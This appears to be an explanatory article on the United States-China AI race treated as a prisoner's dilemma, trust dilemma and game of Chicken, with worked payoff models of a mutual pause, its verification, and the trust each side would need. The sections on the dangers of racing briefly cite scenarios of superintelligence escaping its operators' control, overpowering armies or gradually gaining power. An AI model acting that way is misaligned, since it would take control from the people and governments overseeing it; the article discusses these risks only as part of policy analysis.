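# The United States, China and the AI Race as a Prisoner's Dilemma: Why Training Runs That Cannot Be Checked Block a Mutual Pause

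## The choice between pausing and accelerating, and the games used to describe it

The AI race is the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, and between the companies based in them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public strongly supports building it.

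Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that most critics of a pause argue that it is not feasible. These critics accept that both states might be better off if both stopped, but say that each would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, call this a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute over a pause is about whether this game correctly describes the choice the two states face.

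### What a pause would stop

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, using many chips over weeks or months. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model more capable than any before it. The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, Gan (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute that draw on the same chips: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm.

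A pause, as Gan models it, halts only the research that makes models stronger. Existing models go on answering customers, safety research continues, and companies keep installing chips. In Gan's illustrative calibration, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training a stronger model, so a state that honoured a one-year pause would come out of it with four times the compute it had at the start. (The growth rate is an assumption, not an estimate for either country.)

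A pause would not remove all danger. Gan separates the risk of using a model of a given capability from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops only the risk from new training. The risk from models already in use remains, though it falls as safety research accumulates.

### Two states with nobody above them

Roussel and colleagues model only two states for the usual reason, which is that the computing infrastructure and talent that superintelligence would require are immensely concentrated. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model two countries, which they treat as identical, and apply the results to the United States and China. They assume that governments guide what their companies do, so that each country makes a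 single choice.

The world outside these models is multipolar, with several independent actors and no authority above them that could hold them to a promise. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, traced the difficulty to sovereignty. A state cannot hand final control over its conduct to anyone else, so it cannot guarantee that it will keep its word, even when keeping it would benefit everyone. The simplest case of this problem involves two states, and additional states and private firms complicate it.

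### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each state chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause or to accelerate. Each state then faces four possible outcomes: a mutual pause, a mutual race, a sole advance (it alone accelerates) and a sole pause (it alone pauses). In the table below, 4 marks a state's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is the United States' ranking and the second is China's.

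| | China pauses | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States accelerates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States gets 1 by pausing and 2 by accelerating. Accelerating is therefore a dominant strategy for the United States, meaning that it is the best choice whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so accelerating is its dominant strategy too. Both accelerate and get 2, although a mutual pause would have given each of them 3.

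The mutual race is also the only equilibrium in this table, meaning the only outcome in which neither state gains by changing its choice alone. A state that stopped alone would fall from 2 to 1. A mutual pause is not an equilibrium, because either state could move from 3 to 4 by resuming alone.

To reason this way, each player needs to know only its own ranking of the outcomes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The same entry describes a weaker version in which just one player has a dominant reason to defect, or refuse to cooperate, which here means accelerating. A state might prefer a mutual pause to advancing alone, but face a rival that will accelerate regardless. If the first state knows this, and fears pausing alone more than a mutual race, it accelerates too. A pause can therefore fail even when one of the two governments has no wish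 to exploit it.

The table is a prisoner's dilemma because of the order in which each side ranks the outcomes. If every 4 became 400 and every 1 became minus 1,000, accelerating would still be the better reply to either choice. In a game played once, as Oye notes, only the order matters in theory. A change in the stakes alters the game when it is large enough to change that order.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it one hundred times to see whether people would settle on the equilibrium, in which both players defect. The colleagues cooperated in some rounds. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, so the result did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational.

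Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed. Many accounts, including that of Abraham and colleagues, also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but the earliest printed use that historians have found is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

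### The trust dilemma and Chicken

Two other games recur in writing on an AI pause, and each differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one small change in the ranking. If a state ranks a mutual pause above a sole advance, the game is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. If the state still ranks a sole advance first and a mutual pause second, but ranks a mutual race below a sole pause, the game is Chicken.

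| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Sole advance | Mutual pause | Mutual race | Sole pause | Mutual race |
| Trust dilemma | Mutual pause | Sole advance | Mutual race | Sole pause | Mutual pause, and also mutual race |
| Chicken | Sole advance | Mutual pause | Sole pause | Mutual race | One state accelerates and the other pauses |

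The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to chase a smaller animal, and then the stag escapes. No hunter gains by leaving as long as the others stay, but each may still leave because he doubts that they will.

How much a hunter must trust the partner before choosing the stag depends on the size of the payoffs, even though their size does not affect what kind of game this is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, hunting the stag together is worth 4, hunting it alone is worth 0, and catching a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. A hunter who thinks the partner is 50% likely to hunt the stag expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. The stag is the better bet only if the hunter is more than 75% sure of the partner.

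Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that states face this game when conflict becomes so costly that both rank mutual defection last. A state that expects its rival to accelerate is then better off pausing alone than joining the race. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will never yield. Fear of catastrophe can restrain a state, but its rival can exploit that fear.

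### Which ranking a state holds

The technology alone doesn't determine which game applies, because each government's ranking of the outcomes depends on what it values and believes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a coefficient of rivalry. A state that pauses alone loses security as its rival advances, which explains why states fear pausing alone and are drawn to advancing alone. The formula does not by itself explain why a mutual pause should be better than a mutual race, since two equally capable rivals have the same security in either case if the coefficient is one. The preference for a mutual pause has to come from something else, such as a shared danger of losing control of the systems, and people disagree about how great that danger is. Abraham and colleagues find that a single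 table of payoffs changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the shared risk exceeds the expected reward for accelerating.

Verbal descriptions of AI risks often fit more than one game. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks with six standard games. The model classed 604 entries as involving strategic interaction between several actors, and these fitted about three games each on average. The researchers made the matching deliberately inclusive, which raises the average, and the entries describe risks rather than the preferences of actual governments. Even so, it seems unwise to infer a prisoner's dilemma from an arms race alone.

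There may also be no dilemma. Oye calls a situation Deadlock when at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If Washington or Beijing would rather both race than both pause, an agreement to pause would not benefit both sides, and better inspection would not change that. Oye advised analysts who observe conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to act on a common interest.

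Officials can also omit an outcome from the table. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum that compared three possibilities for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds, Russia builds, or both build. Its author concluded that building was advantageous, but did not mention the possibility that neither country would build. Jervis judged that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

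### The security dilemma

Jervis's article is best known for its account of the security dilemma, in which many of the means a state uses to make itself more secure make other states less secure. States that want only safety can therefore come to threaten one another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. AI raises the same difficulty where defensive and offensive uses look alike. For example, a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

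The security dilemma gets worse when leaders do not recognise it. A government that thinks its own build-up is obviously defensive will see no innocent reason for a rival to respond, so it will take the response as proof of hostility. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the case of a pause, this is the fear of being the only one to pause. States feel this fear in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so observers cannot tell from a state's alarm at falling behind which of the two it is in.

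### Wanting to defect and being unable to see a defection

Arguments against a pause often merge two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first, about incentives, is that each state would rather accelerate whatever the other does. The second, about information, is that neither state can tell whether the other has really stopped.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to accelerate is enough to produce a race, even if one country can see the other's choice before making its own. Suppose that China chose first and the United States could see its choice. If China paused, the United States would accelerate, because 4 is better than 3. If China accelerated, the United States would do the same, because 2 is better than 1. China can foresee both replies, so it accelerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same logic in David Hume's story of two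 farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The second farmer could see whether the first had received help, but neither expected the other to return a favour, and both lost their harvests.

In a trust dilemma, visibility can be enough to secure a mutual pause. A state that sees its rival pause does best to pause too, and the rival, knowing this, can safely pause first. Jervis therefore expected inspection to help where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Without inspection, two states may race even though neither wants to cheat. In Chicken, visibility can undermine a mutual pause, because a state that visibly and irreversibly commits to accelerating leaves its rival with no better option than to pause.

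Detection starts to matter in a prisoner's dilemma when one state can respond to what the other has done. A state tempted to break a pause must then weigh the immediate gain from advancing alone against the race that would follow. The prospect of that race deters it only if the other state is likely to notice the breach. Oye warned that the threat of future reprisals loses its force where states cannot reliably detect defection.

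Noticing cheating is of little use if it comes too late. Jervis pointed out that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a more vulnerable state has to act on suspicion. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that their country could safely wait, even if the Soviet Union took a lead. The programme's supporters believed that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

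For an AI pause, the margin consists largely of time. A state makes a secret advance when it keeps developing capabilities in breach of a pause while appearing to comply. Gan calls the time the other country has to act on that advance the response window. A government that learns of the breach after the window has closed is back in the one-shot game, however good its inspectors are.

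## The view that racing is the dominant choice

On this view, the United States should keep developing stronger AI whether or not China does. Its supporters usually warn about what a pause would give away. In October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, disputes his conclusion but quotes the line as a precise summary of the dominant view among policymakers.

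### The political case

AEI had published a similar objection to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole noted that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead to develop them. They concluded that good actors would need AI to block bad ones.

The view crosses party lines. Liccardo (2026), a Democrat in the House of Representatives, opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on building data centres, arguing that slower innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) replied that a ban in the United States would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks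 in place.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

That remark covers only half of what dominance requires. If China is certain to keep racing, the United States does better to race too, but that is true in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. To show that racing is dominant, one must also argue that a state would gain by racing against a rival that had really stopped.

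An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) makes this argument about China. It claims that Beijing favours arms control for AI because Beijing intends to cheat. According to the essay, the rule of law would hold American companies to a treaty, while Communist Party members would ensure that China evaded it, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. If this is right, racing is China's dominant strategy, and even an American government that would gladly honour a pause should race. But the evidence is thin, consisting of historical analogies and a judgement about intentions. The essay also says that China wants arms control because it is behind in several critical areas, which would give it reason to want the leader to stop whether or not it planned to cheat.

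Advocates of a pause reply that they are not asking the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, who spoke at a round of protests in favour of a pause. His plan starts with a conditional agreement among company leaders, then one between the United States and China, and finally an international pause. This answers the objection to pausing alone, but leaves open whether each state would break a joint pause.

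### RAND's one-shot model

Abraham and colleagues set out the conditions under which a state would gain by breaking a mutual pause. They model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. A country can accelerate, which means putting speed ahead of precautions, or keep to a "baseline" of slower, safer development. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI first.

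The country that builds AGI first receives A. The other can still adopt the technology, so it receives a smaller amount, B. If both accelerate or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the dangers of haste, such as misuse, war between great powers, or an AI system that nobody controls.

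If we assume for now that the baseline is a pause, a state can expect the following payoffs. The example uses A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, on an arbitrary scale.

| Outcome for a state | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sole advance | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 |
| Mutual pause | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 |
| Mutual race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 |
| Sole pause | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 |

Suppose that the rival pauses. A state that accelerates raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than coming second. The expected reward for accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c, so a state gains by accelerating when

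(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, a state that holds back wins with probability x, and a state that also accelerates wins with probability one half. Accelerating again gains the state (0.5 − x)(A − B), but now it brings no further loss, because both states already bear c. Accelerating is therefore always the better reply to a rival that accelerates. When the inequality holds, it is also the better reply to a rival that pauses, which makes it dominant. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because when both states race, each has the same even chance of winning as when both pause, but both are worse off by c.

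In the example, the reward is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, which exceeds the cost of 1. A state that breaks a mutual pause raises its own payoff from 6 to 6.6 and lowers its rival's from 6 to 3.4. The rival can then raise its payoff to 5 by also accelerating, which lowers the first state's to 5.

The state that breaks the pause gains 0.6 and leaves its rival 2.6 worse off. It breaks the pause because it counts only its own share of the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the same problem among companies, which can profit from deploying AI agents that nobody has checked while society bears much of the risk.

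In the example, the argument would fail if the danger, c, rose above 1.6, because the game would become a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. More generally, the model cannot produce a prisoner's dilemma once c exceeds half the difference between A and B, because the term 0.5 − x in the inequality is always less than one half.

Here c measures only the danger that acceleration adds. If a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 100, a c of 1 means that acceleration makes the disaster one percentage point more likely. Someone can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still think it rational to race, as long as racing adds little to a danger that exists anyway. According to the essay from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the case for racing rests on a hidden assumption that the harm from losing control would be smaller than the expected gain from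 supremacy.

### Whether a second racer adds danger

In this model, a mutual race is an equilibrium no matter how large c is. If c were 100 in the example, each state would get minus 94 in a mutual race, while a state that paused alone would get minus 95.6. A government facing near-certain disaster would still do slightly better by racing than by pausing alone.

This odd result follows from the assumption that both states incur c in full as soon as one of them accelerates, even if the slower state eventually wins. A state that then joins the race adds no danger. ITIF's claim that an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place depends on a similar assumption, that other countries would create most of the danger without American help.

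Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If the first racer creates a danger of c and the second adds a danger of d, a state whose rival has paused still compares the reward of 1.6 with c, but a state whose rival is racing compares it with d.

| Danger from first racer (c) | Danger added by second (d) | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to a race | Game |
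|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Accelerate | Accelerate | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 2 | Accelerate | Pause | Chicken |
| 2 | 1 | Pause | Accelerate | Trust dilemma |
| 2 | 2 | Pause | Pause | None: both pause |

Racing is dominant only in the first row. Abraham and colleagues regard the game of Chicken as unrealistic within their model, but that judgement depends on assuming that the second racer adds nothing.

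It seems unlikely that d is zero, because an accident could happen in either of two hurried programmes. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing the same disaster, the second would add 0.99 of a percentage point to the total risk, almost as much as the first. Then c and d would be nearly equal, and the example would stay close to the first or the last row. Racing is dominant if the danger from each programme is small, and pausing is if it is large. A reader who thinks the danger is large therefore has reason to doubt the claim that the United States might as well race because China will.

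### When the baseline is a real pause

In Abraham and colleagues' baseline, both countries keep working and one of them is sure to build AGI. The payoff of 6 is the expected value of an even chance of receiving 10 or 2. During a real pause, neither country trains the models that would bring those payoffs, so a mutual pause is worth some other amount, S, which depends on how a government values life with existing systems and what it expects once training resumes.

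A real pause also makes it more dangerous to stop alone. A careful state might still win 30% of the time, but a state that has stopped training has a much smaller chance. If x falls to zero, a sole advance is worth 9 in the example, a mutual race 5 and a sole pause 1. A state that holds back against a racing rival then loses 4 by doing so, compared with 1.6 before.

The game the two states face then depends on S. If S is between 5 and 9, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If S is above 9, they face a trust dilemma. If S is below 5, both would rather race than pause together, which Oye calls Deadlock.

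Even a mild preference for having AGI sooner can produce Deadlock. Suppose a pause only postpones AGI and both states develop it carefully afterwards. If a government values the delayed payoff at 90% of an immediate one, S is 5.4 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 80%, S is 4.8 and the government prefers the race.

Some objections to a pause are arguments that S is low. In the same response to the Sanders and Casar bill, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. These benefits would be lost or delayed even if China joined a pause and kept to it. Someone who gives them enough weight would reject even a perfectly verifiable agreement. The argument about China, by contrast, would lose much of its force if the United States could be sure that China had stopped.

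### Unequal states and uncertain prizes

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical. But in April 2026, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. A country that is ahead has less to gain from sprinting, because it will probably win anyway.

Suppose the leader wins 70% of the time when both states make the same choice. If accelerating alone raises its chance to 80%, it gains 0.1 × 8, or 0.8, which is less than the 1 it loses by accelerating. The leader would rather both paused. But if the state behind can raise its own chance from 30% to 50% by accelerating alone, it gains 1.6, so it accelerates. The leader then accelerates too, to bring its chance back up from 50% to 70%.

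China, the state that is behind, may not have so much to gain. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading and adopting AI than about building the most advanced models. If coming first were worth only 4 more to China than coming second, rather than 8, its reward in the original example would be 0.8 and it would prefer a mutual pause. Only the United States would then have a dominant reason to race.

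However, a state can have a strong reason to race even if it doesn't particularly want to win. The reward for racing depends on the difference between A and B, so a government that fears coming second has the same incentive as one that wants to come first. NDTV Profit reported that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but his remark and Bessent's are both mainly about how bad it would be to lose.

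How bad losing would be depends partly on what the race is for. In congressional testimony, Beall (2025) distinguished two races with China, one a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage and the other a race to superintelligence. The idea of a single winner fits the second race much better than the first.

In commercial AI, the second-placed country can catch up. The Straits Times reported American worries about freely downloadable Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost. It also reported that US agencies had accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems. If followers can catch up this cheaply, B is close to A and advancing alone brings little reward. If B were larger than A, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The case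 for racing therefore relies on superintelligence giving the winner an advantage that a rival a few months behind could not erode.

The case for racing does not depend on AGI being certain to arrive. If AGI had only a 50% chance of arriving whatever the states did, every payoff in the table would halve and their order would stay the same. If racing itself makes AGI more likely, the order changes in favor of racing. Suppose that AGI is certain if either state accelerates but has only a 50% chance if neither does, and that both get nothing if it never arrives. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 and a mutual race is still worth 5, so both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint.

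Disagreement about the danger also favours racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments make the same estimate of c. If one government estimates it at 1 and the other at 2, accelerating is the dominant choice only for the first, but that is enough to start a race.

### Why rivalry makes restraint harder

The analysis so far has treated each state as caring only about its own payoff. Many people in Washington also care about how the United States compares with China. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI system in late 2022. The technology might have been much the same, but its arrival would have meant something quite different to Americans.

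A simple way to add this concern to RAND's model is to let each state value its own payoff minus r times its rival's, where r measures the strength of the rivalry. Its gain from breaking a mutual pause becomes

(1 + r)(0.5 − x)(A − B) − (1 − r)c.

The first term grows with r because any increase in the state's expected winnings is a loss to its rival, and the state now values both its own gain and the rival's loss. The second term shrinks as r grows because the danger hurts the rival too. In the original example, a state gains 0.6 by breaking the pause when r is zero, 1.9 when r is 0.5 and 3.2 when r is 1.

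Rivalry also makes an agreement less worthwhile. Without rivalry, a mutual pause is better than a mutual race by 1. When r is 0.5, the difference falls to 0.5, and when r is 1, it disappears, because both outcomes leave the two states level.

This may help explain why a government can rule out a pause and still cooperate in other ways, such as through incident alerts, which do little to change who is ahead. In November 2026 Bessent supported a dialogue with Beijing in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

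The calculation is less convincing when c stands for a catastrophe, because it treats a disaster in one's own country as partly offset by an equal disaster in the rival's, and few governments would see it that way. If rivalry applies only to winning and losing, and each state counts its own danger in full, accelerating remains dominant as long as (1 + r)(0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. In the example, setting r to 1 raises the danger needed to overturn the case for racing from 1.6 to 3.2. Above that level, even a state that cares as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains would prefer that both stop.

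## The view that a mutual pause can hold once both sides fear losing control

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the shared danger, c, exceeds the expected reward for accelerating. Several researchers argue that superintelligence would put the United States and China in this position. They claim that even a state concerned only with its own survival would want a joint pause and would keep to it if it trusted its rival enough.

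### Why the assumptions behind a race also make it dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that advocates of racing already make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every other state. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Without defending either assumption, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous, even for the country that is winning.

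A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. It would also have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. A government that saw a rival building an AI system that could provide this advantage would regard it as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike, because it would rather risk escalation than be permanently subjugated. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

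The leading state would be safe from attack if its rival did not grasp what superintelligence meant, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal so much construction, electricity use and research staff. The rival might also hold off attacking because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Espionage could also reassure the rival by letting it keep pace with stolen research, but the leader would then lose its advantage.

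A state that finished first would still have to control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, loss of control is both more likely and more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system able to overpower every other army could also overpower its owner's. And for one country's system to outclass all others, AI would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to find new methods of control.

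Even a system that obeyed its operators could damage the country that built it. Whoever ran it, perhaps a company or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American government racing to defend liberal democracy would probably undermine it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add slower dangers, such as a series of social disruptions that ends in collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. They stress that these risks rest on different assumptions. Someone who doubts that AI would ever seize power may still fear a preventive war, so a high estimate of c does not depend on a single prediction.

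Katzke and Futerman's argument can persuade only someone who expects a decisive advantage. A government that wants better AI for its economy or armed forces can reject that assumption and keep developing AI. Katzke and Futerman accept this but say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. That distinction would be hard to maintain if companies reached superintelligence by improving the models they already sell.

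### How much trust a pause requires

As in the stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than accelerating by the difference between a mutual pause and a sole advance. If the rival races, pausing is worse by the difference between a mutual race and a sole pause. Weighting each difference by its probability shows that a state should pause when its confidence in the rival exceeds

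(mutual race − sole pause) ÷ [(mutual pause − sole advance) + (mutual race − sole pause)].

In Abraham and colleagues' example, where A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the reward for accelerating is 1.6. A state loses 1.6 if it pauses while its rival races, and gains c − 1.6 if it keeps a mutual pause. To justify pausing, its confidence that the rival will also pause must therefore be at least 1.6 ÷ c.

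| Outcome for a state | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual pause | 6 | 6 |
| Sole advance | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Mutual race | 4 | 2 |
| Sole pause | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Confidence needed to pause | 80% | 40% |

When the danger, c, is 2, a state loses 1.6 if it trusts a rival that cheats and 0.4 if it distrusts a rival that complies. The first loss is four times the second, so the state needs odds of at least four to one that the rival will comply before it pauses. Doubling the danger raises the loss from needless distrust to 2.4, and the state can then pause even if it thinks the rival is more likely to race than to comply.

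This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". Neither government would want to cheat if it expected the other to comply, so inspectors would only have to raise each government's confidence in the other above the threshold. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, which are not estimates of the danger, are 10 for a mutual pause, 2 for a sole advance, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for a sole pause. These put the threshold at only 11%. Gan, by contrast, assumes payoffs that give each country a reason to advance secretly even though both gain from restraint, which makes the cost of monitoring much more important.

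Katzke and Futerman also say that the threshold falls as a mutual pause becomes more attractive relative to a mutual race. This holds in the table above, but not in general. If a mutual pause were worth 10, a sole advance 9, a mutual race 1 and a sole pause minus 20, a state would need about 95% confidence that the other would pause, despite the large gap between pausing together and racing together. A decisive military advantage for the other side would make pausing alone terrible. If the difference between winning and losing grew tenfold and the danger did too, the threshold would not change. It would fall only if the danger grew faster than that difference.

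A complete halt, which could reduce x to zero, also requires more trust. If a mutual pause is still worth 6, the required confidence is 4 ÷ c, so c must reach 10 before 40% confidence is enough. But the threshold falls if a second racer adds danger of its own, because joining a race becomes less attractive. In the original example, where c is 4, an extra danger of 1 from the second racer lowers the threshold from 40% to 20%.

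Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state that fears losing control would still race. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, but it would then need to be more than 90% confident in Chinese restraint. Verification that is far from perfect would be enough only if the danger of going ahead were much higher than 10%.

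Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when rivals can change speed at any time. The players in their model are profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint here means "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety does. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels of danger both are equilibria, and when the danger is high only pacing is.

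Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models for a fixed time. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if that time is short enough, while at high levels it can survive no matter how long the models stay hidden.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two states are equally capable. Their preprint has not gone through peer review. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and Dung is another of the seven.

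They describe the contest with four quantities. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, is how much better it is to win safely than to have the rival win safely. The cost of uncontrolled AI is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty determines how easily luck can overturn a lead.

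In the model, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused. Racing against a paused rival also increases speed by the equivalent of 0.15 on the capability scale. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 surveyed, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters this severe, although median forecasts for human extinction are often around 5%. These answers concern the total danger from advanced AI, but the model's figure should cover only the danger that racing adds, which could be much smaller.

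The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for the harm from uncontrolled AI when the two states are equally capable. The rows use the three combinations of settings that Roussel and colleagues illustrate.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable above | Each state pauses even if the other races above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
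| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In Preemption, below the lower threshold, both states race. Trust, between the thresholds, is the trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, above the higher threshold, both states pause without needing assurance. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome. A smaller winner's advantage also helps because each state has less to fear from losing.

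The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, uncertainty is 0.1, the winner's advantage is 1, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad for each state as a safe win is good. The frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. If it pauses alone, it still wins 62% of the time, because its lead is larger than the 0.15 it gives up. The expected payoffs, with the frontrunner's first, are as follows.

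| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other side does, the frontrunner does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. If the frontrunner joined the race, its chance of winning would rise from 62% to 88%, but the chance of catastrophe would also rise, from about 6% to 15%. Racing against a paused frontrunner raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. So the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) appears, judging by its title, to report the same tendency.

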